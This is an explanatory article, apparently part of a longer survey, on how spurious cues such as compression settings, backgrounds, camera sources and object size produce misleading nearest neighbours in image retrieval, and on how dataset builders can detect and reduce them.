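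Another option is to show typical members of the predicted class instead of the closest ones. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* tested this with 98 people judging predictions for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. People who saw three typical digits judged 70% of the predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for those who saw three ordinary neighbors. The typical digits made wrong predictions look less plausible without lowering people's ratings of right ones. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the system.

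This display seems less promising for spurious cues. The digits were clean and centered, with almost nothing in the background to match on. But in a collection where most cows stand on grass, a typical cow does too, so the display could make a meadow query look even more convincing.

**Source metadata** could reveal some cues that readers can't see. A pathology search could print the hospital, scanner and stain under each neighbor, and a photograph search could print the camera and date. The display would also need to show the count expected by chance. In the prostate search described earlier, a Pittsburgh query would get about one Pittsburgh slide among five random neighbors, so "5 of 5 from Pittsburgh, about 1 expected" would be a clear warning. Random retrieval would produce that result only about once in 4,600 searches. None of the user studies above tested such a display. It would miss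 anything the hospital didn't record, and even when neighbors share a source with the query, that might not be why they matched.

Readers could run the researchers' own test by **repeating the search after editing the query**. In the earlier example of the cow on a beach, with half the weight on the background, the beach cow scored 0.85, the camel 0.60 and the grass cow 0.50. If the reader moves the query cow to a meadow, its background match might become 0.9 with the grass cow and 0.1 with the other two. The grass cow's score then rises to 0.90, while the beach cow's falls to 0.45 and the camel's to 0.20. The query still shows the same cow, so the reader can see that the original ranking depended on the beach.

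One display in the heartbeat study was an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a heartbeat. It drew lines between the old and new results to show which neighbors remained. In one example, stretching a narrow heartbeat brought in more neighbors labeled "normal", as a physician would expect if the network relied on width. Participants used the editor to check whether the network's behavior made medical sense, but it didn't reduce their agreement with wrong predictions, which was 50% with the editor and 48% with neighbors alone. This is only weak evidence against the editor, because everyone used it last and agreement doesn't measure whether participants correctly identified what the network was using.

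Readers can also only test cues they already suspect, which rules out most invisible ones. The system could instead run a few standard edits on every query, such as replacing the background, recompressing the file or shifting the stain, and mark the neighbors that drop out of the results. As with the earlier background swaps, a neighbor that drops out would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a spurious match. The heartbeat study tested only edits that participants chose themselves, and none of the other five studies tested edits.

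## Which dataset conditions make spurious neighbors common

A spurious cue leads a nearest-neighbor classifier to a wrong label only if the embedding gives the cue enough weight to bring images that share it close to the query, and most of those images have a label that is wrong for the query. The cue's weight depends mostly on the network's training data, while the labels depend on the reference set. These are often the same collection, but a hospital that uses a pretrained network with its own slides as the reference set controls only the reference set.

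### When compression gives away the class

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić and colleagues looked for the cause of the sensitivity to cameras and compression described earlier. They suspected that certain subjects tend to come with certain camera and compression settings, so detecting the settings helps a network learn to predict labels or captions.

They measured the link with Cramér's V, which shows how strongly two sets of categories go together. The calculation starts from a table with a row for every class and a column for every compression setting. It compares each cell's count *O* with the count *E* to expect if class and setting were unrelated:

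$$V=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(m-1)}\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}},$$

where *n* is the number of pictures and *m* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when every class has the same mix of settings. With more classes than settings, it is 1 when knowing the class is enough to know the setting. If 95 of 100 cows stood on grass and 95 of 100 camels on sand, V would be 0.9.

For JPEG settings, V was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet collection with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the full collection, which has about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 classes. Both values are low, and part of each is probably chance. Even if the settings were unrelated to class, the ordinary formula would give a V of about √((*C* − 1)/*n*) for *C* classes and *n* pictures, which is 0.028 for the smaller collection and 0.039 for the larger. Neither value is very informative alone, but the comparison seems sound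 because the excess over chance is also bigger in the larger collection.

Networks of four architectures were more sensitive to metadata after training on the larger dataset. That fits the hypothesis, but the larger dataset also has more images and finer classes, and the training recipes differed slightly. The team therefore created the link artificially.

They combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two ways of storing color to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability *q* and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to *q*. Even at *q* = 1, a picture's setting only narrows its class down to the about 45 classes that share it.

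The researchers trained a new ResNet-50 on each version and tested it with a nearest-neighbor classifier. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures didn't drop noticeably when compression was weakly linked to class, but it fell further as the link grew stronger. The gap between the pos-same and neg-same arrangements also widened, so the network was ranking neighbors more by compression. The embeddings also contained more information about resizing, camera maker and aperture, even though only compression was linked to the classes. Two other network designs gave similar results.

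Tying all the pictures of some classes to a setting harmed the embedding more than tying some pictures of every class to one.

This is strong evidence that a link between trace and label can make a network sensitive to the trace. It is weaker evidence about ordinary ImageNet training, because even *q* = 0.1 is about twice the natural V. Another experiment suggests that the link isn't the only cause. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The gap was still 2.0 percentage points for JPEG, slightly smaller than after ordinary training, and 6.1 for resizing, somewhat larger. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training pictures. It's also possible that a network doesn't learn to ignore compression when compression never varies in its training pictures.

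### Camera settings and captions

LAION is a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million pictures in its Re-LAION-2B version still have camera data attached. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these pictures into 6,238 topics and found that the camera data differed clearly between some topics. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

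They drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each and defined a camera label as a combination of maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. In the random sample, V between topic and camera label was 0.255. For a stronger link, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each camera label, which raised V to 0.396. For a weaker one, they cut every topic within a camera label to the size of that label's rarest topic, which lowered V to 0.166. These values aren't comparable with ImageNet's because the categories differ.

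The team trained a CLIP-style model on each subset. The stronger link consistently increased the harm from misleading traces, while the weaker link only tended to reduce it. Ordinary neighbor-based accuracy was highest with the weaker link and lowest with the stronger one. A classifier's ability to predict the metadata from the embeddings followed no clear pattern. Selecting images this way also changes which scenes the model trains on, so the camera link may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, although common topics stayed common in all three subsets.

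### Reducing the cue's weight

One remedy is to train with DINOv2's mix of color changes, grayscale conversion and blur. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to image processing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras.

The other method works on an already trained network. It passes each embedding through an added linear layer, and a classifier predicts the JPEG setting from the result. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the layer to make the classifier less accurate. The layer also learns to push apart images with the same setting while keeping each embedding close to its original. The JPEG labels come from recompressing ImageNet, so they need no manual annotation.

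The table shows neighbor-based accuracy (in percent) and the gaps that misleading traces cause (in percentage points) for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The camera gap is the difference in PairCams recall between the two kinds of distractors.

| Training | Accuracy | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Color changes, gray and blur | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
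| Added layer | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer was trained only on JPEG labels but also reduced the other two gaps. Using both remedies lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, which may not be worthwhile for a network with such small gaps. In the larger ready-made networks, the layer kept accuracy the same or improved it slightly. It often improved results on drawings and degraded pictures, especially in the most sensitive networks, but sometimes worsened them in less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

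### Nineteen landbirds for every waterbird

Even an embedding that gives the cue a lot of weight need not produce wrong labels if the reference set has enough counterexamples. Suppose a reference set holds 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. The query is a waterbird on land, and every neighbor shares its background. The search then has only 50 waterbirds and 950 landbirds to choose from. If each waterbird in that pool is *w* times as likely to be retrieved as each landbird, the expected share of waterbirds among the neighbors is

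$$\frac{50w}{50w+950},$$

which exceeds one half only when *w* is above 19. The network has to favor each waterbird by more than 19 to 1 for the right label to win the vote on average.

In general, if a share *p* of each class has its usual background and the classes are equal in size, the threshold is

$$w > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

It is 3 when *p* is 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Collecting more pictures in the same proportions doesn't change it.

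The assumption that all neighbors share the query's background is extreme. Suppose instead that sharing the background makes a picture *b* times as likely to be retrieved. The 950 waterbirds on water can then contribute as well, and the threshold becomes

$$w > \frac{pb+(1-p)}{(1-p)b+p}.$$

| Preference for the same background, *b* | *p* = 50% | *p* = 75% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
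| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| Same background only | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The threshold stays at 1 if the network ignores the background or if the reference set is evenly split. An even split only keeps the background from skewing the neighbors' labels, so every neighbor may still have a land background.

This calculation averages over random draws, but a real search takes the closest pictures. With *k* = 1, a single waterbird on land in the right pose could be enough, so a few good counterexamples may help more than you would expect from the ratio.

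The example resembles Waterbirds, a standard test collection. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), its creators pasted birds from CUB200 onto photographs of other places and put 95% of each class on its usual background in the training data. The real classes are unequal in size, which makes waterbirds on land much harder than landbirds on water. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. If all neighbors share the query's background, a waterbird on land has about 62 candidates from the wrong class for each one from the right class, while a landbird on water has only about 6.

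Cutting all four groups down to 56 pictures would remove the imbalance but leave only 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Giving rare pairings more weight in the vote would keep all the pictures. Both methods need a background label for every picture. Balancing the classes alone isn't enough, since the classes in the invented example were already equal in size.

### Each class from one session or place

If a photographer takes all the pictures of one plant disease on a cloudy morning and all those of another on a sunny afternoon, the lighting becomes a cue for the disease. The dataset may contain no counterexamples. The link between lighting and disease also covers whole classes, and this arrangement had the stronger effect in the compression experiments.

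Spurious neighbors are probably common in PlantVillage, a popular collection of 54,305 leaf photographs in 38 classes. The leaves lie on plain gray or black backgrounds, which should have nothing to do with disease. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every picture to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A simple classifier trained on those pixels predicted the right class 49.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The same procedure on handwritten digits gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected by chance.

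The background pixels clearly hold information about the class. Noyan attributes this to the conditions under which people took the pictures. This is plausible, but no session-by-session record confirms it. He also found that the blur of the leaf alone predicted the class 10.0% of the time, and concluded that removing the background doesn't remove the cue. That result is less convincing, because random guessing is a weak baseline when some classes are much larger than others.

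Unequal class sizes inflated the results of a similar test. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained networks on whole images from eight plant datasets, then tested them on small patches, mostly of background. On DeepWeeds, the networks labeled 51.7% of patches correctly, against 11.1% by chance. But accuracy fell to about chance when the classes were balanced, so the networks had apparently given most patches the label of one very common class. On OpenSprayer, accuracy was 70.2%, against 50% by chance, and most of that advantage remained after balancing.

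Dalal and colleagues tested whether networks trained on leaves could classify a magnified patch of background, which the networks had never seen by itself. On a 15-class version of PlantVillage, accuracy was only 12.9%, against 6.7% by chance. This is compatible with Noyan's result, because Noyan trained a classifier to use the background and so measured how much information it contained. Neither study retrieved neighbors, but in pathology, confounding features shared by images from the same hospital can produce wrong neighbors in this way.

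Adding pictures to a dataset can create a new spurious cue. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 18 had only field pictures and 28 had only laboratory pictures. A network could narrow down the class just by recognizing whether a picture was taken in a field or a laboratory.

### Several images from one source

A camera trap, which takes pictures automatically when an animal passes, often records a burst of nearly identical frames. If ten frames show one fox in front of one tree, five of them can be the five nearest neighbors of the next picture from that camera. The vote is then 5 to 0 for fox, although all five neighbors come from a single encounter. Photographs from one product listing cause a similar problem when they share a setting.

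Some wildlife projects now try to prevent a query from being matched to images from its own encounter. *GorillaWatch* (2025) identifies gorillas by a vote of five neighbors and excludes all images from the query's encounter before each search. To keep each encounter on one side of the split, *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024) divides its collections by time where timestamps exist and otherwise groups images that are close in an embedding such as DINOv2's.

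Held-out and training pictures can share a location even when no animal encounter appears in both sets. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports on British camera-trap pictures that were split with groups of similar images kept together. Between 16% and 18% of the held-out pictures still shared a camera framing with a training picture, even though they showed a different animal at a different time.

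Repeated locations don't always dominate an image embedding. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) grouped wolf pictures by DINOv3 embedding and shows example groups in which all six pictures come from different cameras. This is good evidence that those groups don't depend on one location. But six selected pictures aren't enough to tell how often a wolf picture's nearest neighbors come from the same camera, and pictures from different locations can still share a background, such as snow.

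### Small objects

The smaller an object is, the more the rest of the picture can influence the embedding. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured this by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures, filling the holes, and pasting the objects at three sizes onto either their original background or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers, in percent, for objects in the center of the picture.

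| Object's share of the picture | ConvNeXt, own background | ConvNeXt, random background | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| 14% | 74.4 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 23.4 |
| 6% | 59.6 | 20.2 | 45.8 | 11.8 |

Networks are more likely to rely on the background when the object is small, but this is not inevitable. On random backgrounds, ConvNeXt kept 84% of the accuracy it had on objects' own backgrounds when the objects were largest, but only 34% when they were smallest. Moving the object to a corner mattered less than shrinking it. ImageNet objects fill about half the picture on average, so these networks were trained on relatively few small ones. After Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of every combination, its accuracy for the smallest objects was 54.6% on random backgrounds and 62.3%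 on their own.

Across natural ImageNet classes the relationship was weak. Classes with small or off-center objects were only slightly easier to recognize with the object removed.

An object's size in the frame can also be a cue. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) rendered 3,021 objects on plain gray at five camera distances and searched for the same object at another distance. The network Swin-L ranked the right object first 84.0% of the time when all the stored objects were at one distance, but only 67.7% of the time when they were at all five, which added wrong objects as large in the frame as the query. The second reference set was also five times as large, so the drop can't all be attributed to matching on size. But the team also pasted identical object pixels onto larger and larger gray canvases, and when the object filled 1/36 of the picture, its DINOv3 embedding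 had a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to that of the tightly framed version.

Cropping helps with both problems. In a search among about 100 million photographs, Meivar and colleagues re-ranked the best 1,000 results by comparing the query with cropped regions of each. Re-ranking increased the share of queries for which the right object came first from 55.0% to 76.0%. They attribute at least 51% of the overall gain to matching the object's size in the frame and the rest to removing the surroundings.

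Other retrieval studies also suggest that spurious neighbors are more common when objects are small. Siméoni, Iscen and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised object discovery for instance recognition*, found that ignoring background clutter helped most in large collections with small objects. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) found that whole-picture embeddings did better than local ones for large objects and worse for small ones. In *LeCuration*, Sengupta, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe video-game frames that were grouped together because they shared a location and camera angle, even though they showed different weapons. They attribute this to the weapon's small size on screen, though weapon changes were also rare in the training data. If the labels named weapons, many of these neighbors would have the wrong label.

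### Writers who follow a pattern

Text datasets have a problem like the waterbird one when writers use the same phrase for the same label, as SNLI's crowd workers did. If a query that contains "is sleeping" but isn't a contradiction retrieves only hypotheses with that phrase, contradictions outnumber all other labels among them by about 6 to 1, according to Román Jaimes's counts. The phrase "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, so a query containing it would have no counterexample to retrieve.

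It is unclear how often this happens, because a sentence also shares many other features with its neighbors. There seems to be no experiment that varies how closely writers follow a pattern and then counts the spurious neighbors, so the evidence for this condition is weaker than for compression or object size.

### Test data with the same correlation

In the invented example, a classifier that looks only at the background would label 95% of the birds correctly if the test pictures had the same proportions as the reference set. It would mislabel every waterbird on land, but those make up only 2.5% of the test. On an evenly split test set, its accuracy would be 50%. The Waterbirds test set is therefore evenly split within each class, as is its validation set. *Out of Spuriousity* points out that developers who tune a method on that validation set get information about the test that they wouldn't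 normally have.

The compression experiments isolate this effect. When JPEG setting was strongly linked to class in the training pictures, neighbor-based accuracy fell on the ordinary ImageNet test pictures. When Stojnić and colleagues compressed the test pictures by the same class-based rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with the strength of the link. Both test sets showed the same scenes, but a developer with only the second set would have concluded that the network was improving.

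The effect of a spurious cue is harder to isolate in natural datasets. According to Noyan, a PlantVillage classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other online collections, but those pictures may also have been harder to classify, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. Wildlife researchers left the problem unexamined for years. In 2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* found that none of the earlier camera-trap studies it reviewed had reported results for places absent from training.

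### Checks for a dataset builder

A dataset builder can start by tabulating labels against every recorded attribute, such as camera, date, hospital or writer, and comparing V with its value after shuffling the labels. The counts matter more than V, which can stay low even when one class is strongly tied to an attribute. If one of 1,000 equal classes had all its pictures in one of 22 equally common settings, that class alone would give a V of only about 0.03. The counts also show how heavily typical examples outnumber counterexamples, as in the 19 to 1 ratio for waterbirds. But the table can't reveal a cue that nobody recorded, and web pictures often lack their camera data.

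Training a classifier on the background alone, as Noyan did, needs no records. This test should use equal numbers of images from each class, or at least compare the classifier's score with the score from always guessing the largest class. It can detect unrecorded differences in light or surroundings without identifying them, but it misses anything confined to the object, such as a watermark across it. A high score also doesn't prove that a particular embedding uses the cue.

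To test an embedding, the builder can remove all reference images from the query's source and see how far accuracy falls. If the source wasn't recorded, grouping similar images will find most bursts. It will probably miss two very different scenes from the same camera, or two unrelated tumors from the same scanner, because it relies on overall similarity.

Pos-same and neg-same tests work for any trace that software can add, including one missing from the records, but they can't test a cue that nobody thought of. Training against JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, so a large JPEG gap is at least a reason to suspect other traces.

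A separately collected test set can expose an unknown cue, even when the cue is on the object itself. Noyan recommends a test set that matches the intended use. A drop in accuracy won't identify the cue, and it may only mean that the new pictures are harder. Accuracy may not drop if the new photographers have the same habits as the old ones.

Noyan also advises controlling or randomizing such conditions before collecting data. A photographer who alternates between diseases during each session keeps the light from correlating with the label, even if nobody records the weather. Alternating doesn't help when the condition comes with the subject, as water often does with ducks, so a photographer of ducks would also have to look for some on land.
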